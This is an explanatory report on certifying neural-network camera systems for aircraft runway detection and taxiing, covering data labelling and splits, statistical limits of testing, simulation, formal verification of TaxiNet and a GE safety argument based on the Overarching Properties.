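Daedalean's real images came from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to label each one, or about 1,100 hours in total. The company added more than 30,000 synthetic images and varied the training images, for example by changing their brightness, which brought the total to about 100 million training samples. The variations can train a network to handle different lighting, but they add no new airports to the data.

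Labelling errors are especially dangerous when they are systematic, because the network learns them. Daedalean therefore had one team request and inspect the labels and another produce them. The inspector checks a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch, but does not correct individual labels, because that would leave the errors outside the sample in place. For example, if 4 labels in a sample of 200 are wrong, a batch of 10,000 probably contains about 200 errors, and correcting the sample would fix only 4 of them.

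The company's storage system does not allow anyone to change or delete a file. Each file carries a checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) and a record of the files it came from. Engineers can use these records to trace a trained network back to the flights that supplied its images and see whether a faulty recording went into it. The checksum method, MD5, detects accidental damage well but is no longer considered secure against deliberate tampering.

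### Why developers keep the test images apart

Learning assurance uses three sets of images. Developers fit the network's weights to the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set, and use the test set only to evaluate the version they choose.

The validation images cannot serve as the final test because choosing the version that scores best on them favours lucky results. Suppose developers compare 100 versions, each with a true miss rate of 5% of runways, and test each on a different set of 2,000 images. By chance, the measured rates would typically differ from 5% by about half a percentage point, and the lowest would probably be below 4%. On new images, the version with the lowest rate would still miss about 5%.

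How developers divide the images into training and test sets is just as important. At six images a second, a 90-second approach produces 540 images, and neighbouring ones look almost the same. If developers divide them at random, they test the network on near-copies of its training images. The 2026 study on runtime monitoring kept all images of a runway in the same set for this reason. Daedalean used several validation sets, ranging from randomly chosen images to whole approaches and whole runways left out of training. A random split alone would not have revealed the gap in its results between familiar and unfamiliar runways.

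In EASA's worked example of a landing system, separate groups create the development data and the test data, and the developers have no access to the test data. Using separate groups also tests the requirements, because if the groups interpret "threshold" differently, results on the two data sets will differ and someone will have to find out why. The FAA project did not try this separation, partly because of the cost of a separate test set. EASA may allow some overlap between the sets for components whose failure would do little harm.

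### Training and checking the network

Before training starts, the team chooses how to measure accuracy and what result is good enough. The training records have to show that both stayed the same in every experiment. EASA also expects developers to repeat the training on different parts of the data. If leaving out a few flights makes the network much worse, its performance depends too heavily on those flights.

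Verifying the trained model includes checking for patterns in its errors as well as measuring their average size. A network that is slightly wrong everywhere may be easier to handle than one that is very accurate except when the sun is behind the runway. Such a pattern can point to missing data, and the safety engineers need to know about it. Daedalean blurred parts of its images to see which parts affected the output. If blurring a hangar changed the network's estimate of where the runway threshold was, the network would probably have memorised the airport instead of learning what a runway looks like.

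Developers also report any new limits they find during development to the safety engineers. For example, if the network needs brighter images than planned, guidance will become unavailable earlier on winter afternoons, and the safety engineers have to include that in the hazard assessment.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Daedalean trained its network on graphics processors with TensorFlow, a widely used open-source library. Engineers often simplify a network to fit it onto flight hardware, for example by removing weights with little influence or storing the rest less precisely. If 8-bit numbers represent weights between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.1234 becomes about 0.1255. One such change is harmless, but millions together might move an estimated runway edge by a pixel, which matters most at long range.

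Engineers cannot tell whether a converted network still works by inspecting its rounded weights, so they repeat the accuracy tests on it and measure its speed and memory use. Cima and colleagues consider preserving performance guarantees during conversion a fundamental requirement. Repeating the tests also reduces the need to trust the training software, because the tests are run on the model that will be used in the aircraft.

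The conventional standards, DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, apply to the program or chip that runs the network. They can help show that it performs the network's calculations correctly, but not that the network can detect runways. For this reason, Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that engineers have to compare the converted model with the original after the converted model is integrated into the larger software or system. Tests of the complete system then show how tracking and filtering affect the network's errors.

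### The planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983

SAE and EUROCAE want to turn these ideas into an industry standard for the United States and Europe, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Their joint committee has been working on it since 2019, and publication has been delayed several times. In 2021 it was expected at the end of 2022, and EUROCAE later gave a target of December 2025. In a presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee moved the date to June 2026 and reported that a first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. A public review in Europe began in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

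The target publication date has since moved again. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives the date as 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to work without them.

The draft adds a layer for the machine-learned component between ARP4754, the standard for whole systems, and the standards for software and hardware. This layer has its own steps for requirements, data, model design, validation and verification, much like the lower part of the W. Software or hardware engineers then implement the finished model under DO-178C or DO-254.

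The first edition of the standard covers equipment for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic control. It is restricted to supervised learning with fixed weights and goes no higher than assurance level C, in line with EASA's initial limit. It leaves out information security and human factors, on which the committee is preparing separate reports. A manufacturer could therefore meet the whole standard without showing that a pilot would notice a wrong output.

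According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. Two teams could follow the same steps and produce networks of very different quality. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, how confident engineers can be in that figure, and how much small changes in the input affect the output. This demand is reasonable and compatible with the W-shaped process, which already includes tests of the final model. The disagreement is mostly about which kind of evidence should matter more. EASA is more worried about timing, because it wants to use the standard in its own rules.

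### A runway sign reader under the existing standard

A new standard may not be necessary for functions with little effect on safety. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel argue this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, using a hypothetical system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. The same network would need level D to read signs aloud to the pilot, level C to brake automatically if the aircraft passed a "no entry" sign, and level B or A to steer an aircraft without a pilot.

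At level D, DO-178C requires developers to test the software against its main requirements, but not to write detailed requirements for the code or measure which parts of it the tests run. This removes most of the mismatch between the standard and neural networks. Dmitriev et al. treated the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them for accuracy and consistency. They also sorted the test images into folders by requirement, so that reviewers could see whether each requirement had a test. They concluded that a network could meet all the necessary level D objectives.

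The researchers used a flight simulator to produce 500 images of signs at four airports and took about 50 real images from online cockpit videos. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs, and it found more than 99% in the combined test images. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers divided the simulated images at random, so the same sign could appear in both training and testing. The test images also became part of development, because when early test results were poor, the researchers studied the failures, improved the data and trained the network again until it passed. In addition, their main measure was the share of real signs found, which false detections do not lower, although they separately tested some images without signs.

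Dmitriev and colleagues meant to demonstrate a method and did not present the tests as exhaustive. The argument for level D is still convincing, because a pilot who hears the wrong sign read out can look at the sign. But it succeeds largely because DO-178C requires so little at that level that a network can meet the objectives without strong evidence that it will work at a new airport.

The argument is harder to make at level C, where DO-178C also requires detailed requirements and code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues list both as unsolved problems for neural networks. However, Schumann (2022), in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk to the standards committee, presented the method as suitable for level C too. Meeting the coverage objective would prove very little if one image can run almost all the code.

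Combining two different sign readers could avoid the problem, because each would then need only level D. This works only if they rarely make the same mistake. Two networks with different designs but the same training images could both miss a type of sign that those images do not contain.

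## How much can testing and mathematical verification prove?

A sign reader that misses one runway sign in a hundred can still be useful, because the pilot can read the sign too. Automatic landing has to meet far stricter limits, such as no more than one landing in a million outside the permitted area. Testing can support a figure that low only with a very large number of landings, so developers also use simulation and mathematical proof, which cover different parts of the problem.

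### How many landings without a failure?

Suppose that a landing system fails with probability p on every landing, and that the landings are independent. The probability of n landings in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The table shows how many landings are needed to establish it, and how long a fleet of 100 aircraft would take to complete them if each landed six times a day.

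| Failure rate to be shown | Landings without a failure | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Half a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 14 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 14,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a failure rate of one in 100,000 would then take about 474,000 landings. In practice it would take longer, because developers would probably retrain the network after the failure. Strictly speaking, the count would then start again because the retrained network is a different network.

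Daedalean reportedly flew a total of eighteen approaches in its flight tests with the FAA. Even if all of them had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15%.

Testing cannot show that conventional software meets the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures either, but authorities accept its traceable development as evidence instead. The developers of a trained network depend more on test results. A large fleet that records the system's output without using it can collect enough data to verify the limit for a major failure, about one in 100,000, but not the limit for a catastrophic failure.

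### Why thousands of frames are not thousands of trials

A camera produces test data quickly. At 540 images per approach, a hundred approaches yield 54,000 images. If these were independent trials, a clean result would show that the network fails on fewer than one image in 18,000. But all the images from one approach show the same runway under the same sun, through the same dirt on the lens. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with the formula

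effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 54,000 images are worth about 980 independent ones. If the errors within an approach are always the same, they are worth 100.

The three-second correlation that Balduzzi and colleagues measured is not conclusive, because some errors, such as a wrong runway width in the database, affect every approach to that runway.

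The number of runways tested matters more than the number of approaches when the claim is about unfamiliar runways. LARD 2.0 set aside about 130 airports for testing. A detector that worked at all of them could still fail at 3/130, or about 2%, of all airports. That estimate assumes a random sample, but Bougacha and colleagues chose busy airports, so small airfields without an ILS, where a camera would be most useful, are underrepresented.

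### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound limits how far a network's measured error rate can be from its true error rate on new inputs. One of the simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test images and a margin ε,

P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives

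n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

By Hoeffding's inequality, if a network misses 3% of the runways in 18,400 independent images, its true miss rate is between 2% and 4%, with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the number of weights, so the result applies to networks of any size. The inequality is a poor tool for rare failures because it does not use the fact that they are rare. Narrowing the margin of error from one percentage point to one in 100,000 would require 18 billion images.

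The calculation also assumes that the developers chose the network before they ran the test. If they compare 100 networks on the same images and want the guarantee to hold for all of them, the 2 in the formula becomes 200 and the number of images required rises to about 41,500. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantee.

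Developers would also like a guarantee based on their many training images, but training in effect chooses among all possible settings of the network's weights. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 256^1,000,000 settings, and the same calculation then requires about 28 billion images. Researchers have found sharper bounds, which EASA had experts test in a two-year project called MLEAP. In May 2024, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) reported that the bounds can be precise for networks of moderate size but are inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of the weights even favoured networks that generalised worse.

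A separate test set is therefore the better evidence for a network that processes images. Its weakness is the assumption that the test images have the same mix of conditions as future flights. Cima and colleagues call this assumption an essential prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data. The assumption fails when an operator adds new airports, snow arrives, or the camera lens ages.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only an average. Suppose the sun is low and straight ahead on 1% of approaches, and the network misses half the runways in those conditions. Those misses add only half a percentage point to the overall miss rate, less than the margin of error in the example, but a pilot flying into the sun would have a one-in-two chance of getting no guidance or wrong guidance.

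One remedy is to make sure that the data include every condition in the right proportion. For MLEAP, Galibert and colleagues looked for tools that could check this. They reviewed more than 80 publications and identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the tools they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and experts had to interpret all the results. The difficulty is fundamental because measuring what is missing from a dataset requires knowing everything the camera could encounter.

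Teaching a network to handle rare cases conflicts with making its data match real flights, because the network learns rare cases properly only if the developers include more of them than occur in service. In the test set, the developers can correct for this by weighting each condition by its real frequency, if they know that frequency.

MLEAP's test cases were transcription of air traffic control messages, detection of damage on parked aircraft, and collision avoidance for drones. None involved a landing camera, but the findings about deep networks and data completeness probably still apply to landing cameras, since damage detection also relies on images.

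### What simulation adds

Simulators can supply images in large numbers. Bougacha and colleagues produced 25,550 runway images with X-Plane in 15 hours. A simulator also provides the exact position of the runway in each image and can repeat an approach with only the wind or the light changed.

Simulation's greatest advantage is that testers can concentrate on rare conditions. If they simulate 10,000 approaches into a low sun and see no failures, the failure rate in low sun is at most 3 in 10,000. If such approaches make up 1% of real flights, they account for at most 3 failures per million landings. It would take about a million ordinary landings to include 10,000 such approaches.

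Simulation results hold only for the simulated world. If drops of water on the lens cause a failure once in 10,000 real landings and the simulator has no drops, a billion simulated landings will not reveal the problem. To show that all such omissions together cause failures in fewer than one in 100,000 landings, testers would again need 300,000 real landings. Simulation therefore saves work only on hazards that somebody has already thought of.

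The most direct way to measure the gap between synthetic and real images is to take a real image, render a synthetic one from the same camera position and angle, and run the network on both. If the network misplaces the runway edge by two pixels in synthetic images and by five in real ones, then tests in the simulator understate its error by more than half. The comparison needs accurate positions for the camera and the runway. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates corresponded to slightly different places in different image sources, and had to build a separate runway database for each source.

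Researchers also compare the images themselves, for example by measuring the root-mean-square difference in pixel brightness or the structural similarity, which reaches 1 when two images have the same edges and patterns. Both measures are easy to calculate but can miss differences that matter for landing. Moving one edge of a distant runway by a pixel hardly changes either score, although in the earlier example it changed the estimated distance by 67 metres.

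Outsiders can rarely check the gap for published landing systems. Bougacha and colleagues note that earlier studies typically relied on proprietary data or a single simulator, and seldom described the intended operating conditions in detail.

### Searching for the worst case

Random tests mostly produce ordinary images, so testers also search for images that cause errors. A search program changes an image, measures how much worse the output becomes, and uses the result to choose the next change.

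*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* searches for image changes that cause failures in a system made up of a network that finds runway corners and geometry code that turns them into a position. The search rotated 100 LARD images, as if the aircraft were banking, and in some trials also changed their contrast. A position error of more than 1,000 metres counted as a failure. For images taken within about 2,600 metres of the runway, rotations of up to about 15° were enough to make the system fail on more than 90% of them. For images taken from further away, the limit had to be raised to about 30°. A common search method that follows the steepest increase in error did no better than random guessing, so a developer who used only that method would have overestimated the system's robustness.

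These results should worry anyone who wants to use such a system in turbulence, but it is hard to judge from them how dangerous it would be. A limit of 1,000 metres is far too loose for landing, and the typical error on unaltered images was already about 200 metres. When the network lost the runway, the study recorded an error of 5,000 metres, so the failure counts do not separate lost guidance from misleading guidance. The program also filled the corners of the rotated images with mirrored scenery, which no real camera would produce.

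After ten rounds, the search had narrowed the range where the worst case might lie by more than 80%. This does not prove that the rest of the range is safe, because the mathematics assumes that the error changes smoothly and that the detector keeps selecting the same runway. Neither assumption holds when the detector loses the runway. Proving that a system has no failures requires a method other than search, which can only prove that failures exist.

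### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a network has a certain property for every input in a defined region. The engineer specifies the region and the property. A program called a solver then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer.

A tiny network shows how this works. Let r(x) be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the network calculate

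y = r(x) − r(x − 1).

The input region is every x from 0 to 2, and the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing a thousand values of x would not prove this, because there are infinitely many others. A solver can instead calculate limits for each term. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property. The solver therefore splits the region into 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5, and 1.5 to 2, and repeats the calculation for each. The upper limits on y are now 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which proves the property for every x in the region.

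In a larger network, each r that can be either zero or positive within the region can double the number of pieces, so 50 of them can give 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Solvers use good limits to avoid checking most of these pieces, but they often run out of time or memory on large networks.

Mathematical verification works best when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Cofer (2023) described using a solver called Marabou to test a neural network for collision avoidance. The solver confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, an unintended behaviour that random testing might have missed.

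The region is much harder to define for a camera. An engineer can take one runway image, allow every pixel to become slightly brighter or darker, and use the solver to check whether any predicted runway corner can move by more than three pixels. A proof that none can covers every combination of those small changes, far more than testing could. But a shadow across the runway changes many pixels by much more, and each new image needs its own proof. The proof also covers only stability, so a network that consistently mistakes a taxiway for the runway could pass.

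Galibert and colleagues found that most robustness proofs are local in this way, except for some networks with few inputs. They recommend combining formal proofs with statistical tests, which cover more of the inputs but give less certainty.

### The TaxiNet proofs

To prove that an aircraft stays on the runway, an engineer has to consider more than one image, because each steering command affects what the camera records next. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They studied TaxiNet, a small network that keeps a light aircraft on the centreline. It estimates the cross-track and heading errors from images taken by a camera on the right wing, and these estimates determine the steering angle. Later work on the same task includes a safety argument by Paul, Prince and colleagues in a GE study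 for the FAA.

Nobody can specify the set of all images that look like a runway, so Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images from four inputs. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two account for differences between images taken from the same position, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. The combined image generator and TaxiNet have only these four inputs, which a solver can handle.

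Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the solver calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that TaxiNet could produce from any generated image. A program used these angles and the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next, and repeated this step until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The method can overestimate this set but not underestimate it, so if it finds no path off the runway, the aircraft cannot leave the runway in the model.

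The aircraft was guaranteed to stay on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. When it started within 10° of the runway's direction, its possible positions shrank to a small area near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards, which probably has no room to turn back anyway.

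The simplifications were severe. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced the original colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 pixels in grey, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. They also replaced their first image generator with a simpler one that the solver could analyse. The generator's training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. In the model, the aircraft moves at a constant 5 metres per second (10 knots), with no wind or skidding tyres.

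The guarantee therefore covers every image the generator can produce, in any order, but no others. Katz and colleagues measured how closely the generator could match each of its training images and found a close match for most. This is a sensible check, but it cannot show how well the generator represents a real camera, another runway or a wet surface.

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes an earlier test of the same controller, in which a search found sequences of small image disturbances that caused it to steer the aircraft off the pavement. Both results are correct, since the later proof did not cover the disturbed images.

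A better image generator makes the guarantee more useful. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents one for the taxiing task. It is about the same size as the old generator but reproduces unseen simulator images more faithfully, raising structural similarity from 0.849 to 0.904. Its extra inputs represent physical quantities such as lighting, whereas the old generator's had no clear meaning. An engineer could therefore state a guarantee for a range of lighting conditions and compare that range with the operational design domain. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no proof connects their generator to a real camera.

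The new proof method was tested on a car's emergency braking, not on taxiing. It settled all 10,000 cells of a problem with grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, where an earlier method had left 38% unsettled. This took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor. On a colour version, the method verified 120 cells in about ten hours with a small network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average. With a larger network, whose average error was 0.17 metres, it verified 10. A manufacturer might therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that it can prove more about.

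Landing cameras are still well beyond this scale. Even after cropping, the images in Daedalean's system have 16 times as many pixels as those in the braking problem.

### A guaranteed pose from runway markings

Another approach uses geometry instead of the image generator. Runway markings have standard shapes, so software can calculate which pixels they could cover from any pose. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) divides all possible poses into boxes and calculates in advance, for each box, every pixel that the markings might occupy. When an image arrives, the software discards the boxes that are inconsistent with it and narrows down the rest. The output is a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one.

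This guarantee is more useful for landing than a proof of stability because it concerns the aircraft's actual position. If every pose in the set is safely on course, so is the aircraft. The method uses images from an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness, and reduces each image to black and white. Ladner and colleagues report accurate results in synthetic and real experiments. The number of boxes could become a problem, since dividing each of the six pose values into only 20 intervals gives 20⁶, or 64 million, boxes.

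The guarantee also depends on assumptions about noise. The engineer has to set a maximum number of wrong pixels, and the method assumes that noise never erases pixels along the edges of the markings. Worn paint or a strip of snow could erase them. The software might then discard the true pose and return a wrong set that still looks guaranteed. If it discarded every box, the empty result would serve as a warning.

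### What the FAA's 2026 report recommends

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a broad assessment published by the FAA in June 2026, evaluates current ways of verifying AI in aircraft. It concludes that assurance methods and certification processes need significant advances before AI can safely be used in safety-critical systems. It calls for better ways to manage the uncertainty in a model's output, and for new AI-specific standards and certification processes. That goes further than the FAA's 2024 roadmap, which favors existing processes wherever they are adequate.

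The research behind the report ended in September 2024, before the newer work on image generators and guaranteed poses. That work would probably not have changed the report's conclusion, since none of it covers a full-size landing network with a real camera. The report also examines run-time assurance and contingency management, which are meant to keep the aircraft safe when a network gives a wrong output in flight.

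## What does a complete safety argument look like for one system?

Test scores, simulations and proofs each support part of the safety case for a trained network. A manufacturer also has to explain why this evidence together shows that the aircraft is safe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives such an explanation for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. The team works for GE companies and did the study for the FAA, which published it in July 2026 but has not adopted it as policy.

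The team chose this system from four candidates using a points scheme that gave high weight to having an existing AI model and to how publishable the work would be, but no weight to how mature the verification evidence was. Those criteria suit a study of arguments, but as a result, the team produced the framework of a safety argument with most of the evidence still missing.

### Three cameras and three networks

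The system could assist a healthy crew or serve as a backup if the pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. One camera sits in the nose and one on each wing. Each camera unit prepares its images and passes them to its own perception subsystem, made up of an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the runway.

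The flight management system, the computer that normally handles the planned route, receives all three pairs of estimates. It calculates a correction and sends commands to the autopilot, which steers the aircraft. The study does not specify how to combine the estimates, but one option is to take the middle value. If the three networks estimated that the aircraft was 3.8, 4.1 and 11 metres to the right of the centreline, this would give 4.1 metres and ignore the outlier.

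Paul and colleagues consider one version of the system in which a pilot can override the autopilot (EASA's Level 2) and another in which no human is involved (Level 3B).

### From lost steering down to a single image

The hazard assessment starts with the whole system and works down to the networks.

| Part | Failure condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
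| Whole system | Incorrect steering | The aircraft cannot land safely |
| The three perception subsystems together | No correction data | The flight management system may be unable to work out the aircraft's alignment |
| The three perception subsystems together | Hazardously misleading correction data | The flight management system may choose a wrong path |
| Neural network | Robustness failure, for example when an image is noisy, tilted or stretched in a way the training data did not cover | Wrong estimates |
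| Neural network | Out-of-distribution input, for example after a change to the camera or its calibration | The filter blocks the image and the network gives no estimate |

Paul and colleagues rate all six as catastrophic, which leads to assurance level A. A robustness failure can produce misleading data and then incorrect steering. When the input filter blocks an image, it replaces a possible wrong output with a missing one, which can contribute to a loss of data and then of steering.

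Replacing a wrong output with a missing one is usually an improvement, but the two have the same severity in this assessment. The filter therefore helps only if another camera still provides good data or a pilot can take over. If darkness causes all three filters to block their images, the aircraft has no steering.

The rating is the same with or without a supervising pilot because, in the team's view, a failure could be catastrophic either way. The team also assumed level A deliberately, to try out its argument on the most demanding case. A rough calculation supports the rating for incorrect steering. An airliner rolling at 60 metres per second (117 knots) and pointing 3° away from the centreline moves sideways at

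60 m/s × sin 3° ≈ 3.1 m/s.

If the aircraft's outer wheels are 12 metres apart and it starts in the middle of a 45-metre-wide runway, a wheel leaves the pavement after about five seconds. The pilot has to notice the error, disconnect the autopilot and steer back within that time. The severity rating is more cautious for lost steering. A lower severity might be justified with a clear warning, good visibility and a pilot ready to take over, but the study does not examine that case separately.

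### What the network was trained on

The images come from the public *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021). They show a single runway in the X-Plane simulator, captured once per second from the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan. The GE study used 179,327 images for training and 26,396 for testing, divided almost equally among morning, afternoon, overcast and night.

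As in the TaxiNet proofs, the network takes only 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images as input. To produce them, researchers cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divided the rest into 128 boxes and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each box. If every value in one layer feeds every value in the next, the network has only about 2,300 weights.

The dataset's creators trained one network on each of the four lighting conditions and a fifth on all of them. The table gives each network's loss on the test images. The loss combines the squared errors in position and angle, so lower is better.

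| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The safety study uses the network trained on all four lighting conditions, which has a loss between 2.7 and 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. Because the network had already seen these conditions in training, Paul and colleagues are generous in taking the results as a sign that it generalises across them. The network trained only on morning images is a better test of performance in unfamiliar light, and its loss rose from 2.3 in the morning to 103 at night.

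Even the network trained only on night images scored 21.6 on them, so a shortage of night images does not fully explain the poor results in the dark. The way the images were reduced may be partly responsible. In daylight, the brightest pixels probably include the white runway markings, but at night they may come mostly from lights.

These losses are hard to convert to metres because they combine a distance with an angle and the study gives no units. If each loss is simply the sum of the average squared errors in metres and degrees, the all-conditions network's typical sideways error is at most √3.7 ≈ 1.9 metres by day and √15.7 ≈ 4 metres at night. For comparison, Boeing required its original taxiing network to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

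This network is a research example, and the evidence for it is nowhere near what level A demands. Even if all 26,396 test images were independent and the network had made no serious error on any of them, its failure rate could still be as high as

3/26,396 ≈ 1 in 8,800 images.

The limit for a catastrophic failure during landing is about one in a billion flights. The dataset's images show only one runway and one camera position, so there are no data for the nose and left-wing cameras. The dataset is also meant for taxiing, not for landing speeds. At 60 metres per second, an aircraft would travel 60 metres between images.

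The search that steered TaxiNet off the pavement shows that the robustness failure in the hazard assessment is a practical concern. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* first tested the controller in 400 simulated daytime runs. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline, and never much more than a metre. These runs did not reveal that 26 disturbed images could take the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline, with no pixel changed by more than 2.8% of the full brightness range.

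Random noise in the camera images can also cause problems. In *SAVER* (2024), every image contained random noise, and the aircraft started 5 metres to one side of the centreline, pointing 10° off the runway's direction. After 100 metres, the aircraft could not be relied on to be within a metre of the centreline even 90% of the time.

### The three Overarching Properties

The safety argument is based on the Overarching Properties, which a working group of government and industry experts developed with FAA support. They are meant for technology that existing standards do not fit. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give the definitions, which in plainer words are:

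- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what the people responsible for it need. Those needs include safety and legal requirements.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning one that would undermine the safety assessment.

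A product must have all three properties. Suppose the runway system has to work on wet runways. If nobody wrote that requirement down, intent fails. If it is written down but the network steers badly in the wet, correctness fails. If the network has also learned to steer towards bright hangars, which nobody asked for, innocuity fails. NASA published the definitions in 2019 with a note that they are not official guidance.

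For each property, the GE team makes a claim and lists the premises that would justify it. The argument covers only the network and its input filter. Conventional standards can cover the cameras, the flight management system and the autopilot. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the argument, which the team developed for a flight recorder's backup power supply. The table combines the premises from that version with the changes made in 2026. The last column illustrates what each premise could mean for the runway system.

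| Property | Premise | What the runway system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover everything the product needs to do | Requirements for position and angle in all permitted conditions |
| Intent | It is possible to verify the requirements | Numerical limits on the errors |
| Intent | The development data suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | Correctly labelled images of many runways |
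| Intent | The design deals with inputs outside the intended range | Rules for blocking images with glare or a dirty lens |
| Correctness | Developers trained the network on the intended data | Records that link the network to approved images |
| Correctness | The data for the final check represent the operating conditions | Separate images that the developers have not used |
| Correctness | The component meets its requirements | Test results for the trained network and for the version on flight hardware |
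| Correctness | The component responds correctly to abnormal inputs | Tests with noisy, tilted and partly blocked images |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | A complete list of harmful behaviour by the network or filter |
| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or on downstream equipment mitigate every one of them | Checks in the flight management system |

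The study's sample requirements do not satisfy the first two premises. They call for the system to calculate the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but not the aircraft's distance from that line. An aircraft could meet them while rolling parallel to the centreline and ten metres to one side. They also set no limit on the error in the angle, so no test could show whether the network is accurate enough. The requirements are only examples, but they show an advantage of this kind of argument, because a reviewer can notice the missing distance without knowing anything about neural networks.

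Another sample requirement, meant to prevent robustness failures, is that the training data include all known, non-malicious variations of the input that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions. Limiting the requirement to known variations makes it achievable, but it then doesn't cover variations that nobody thought of.

Correctness depends partly on work outside the argument. Paul and colleagues assume that the camera units prepare images in exactly the same way during development, final testing and flight, and rely on conventional methods to verify this. If a software update made the cameras average the 20 brightest pixels in each box instead of the 16 brightest, the network would receive images slightly different from those used in its tests, and the earlier results might no longer apply.

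### Why innocuity is the hardest property to show

In ordinary software, engineers can remove code that does not trace to a requirement, or show that it is harmless. They cannot separate a neural network's weights in this way, because the same weight may help to find the centreline in one image and contribute to an error in another.

The GE team therefore argues indirectly, much as in a proof by contradiction. If some part of the network could have an unacceptable impact, the behaviour causing it would be a failure condition. According to the two premises, the safety assessment has found every failure condition and some requirement mitigates each one. The impact therefore cannot occur if the equipment meets those requirements. The argument is valid, but its premises are very hard to establish.

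Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove mathematically that an assessment of a real-world system of this kind has found every failure condition, and they say their own list is incomplete. They partly address this by defining a failure condition broadly, as any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a higher-level failure. This includes an occasional wrong estimate from an ordinary image, which engineers would otherwise accept as normal for a neural network.

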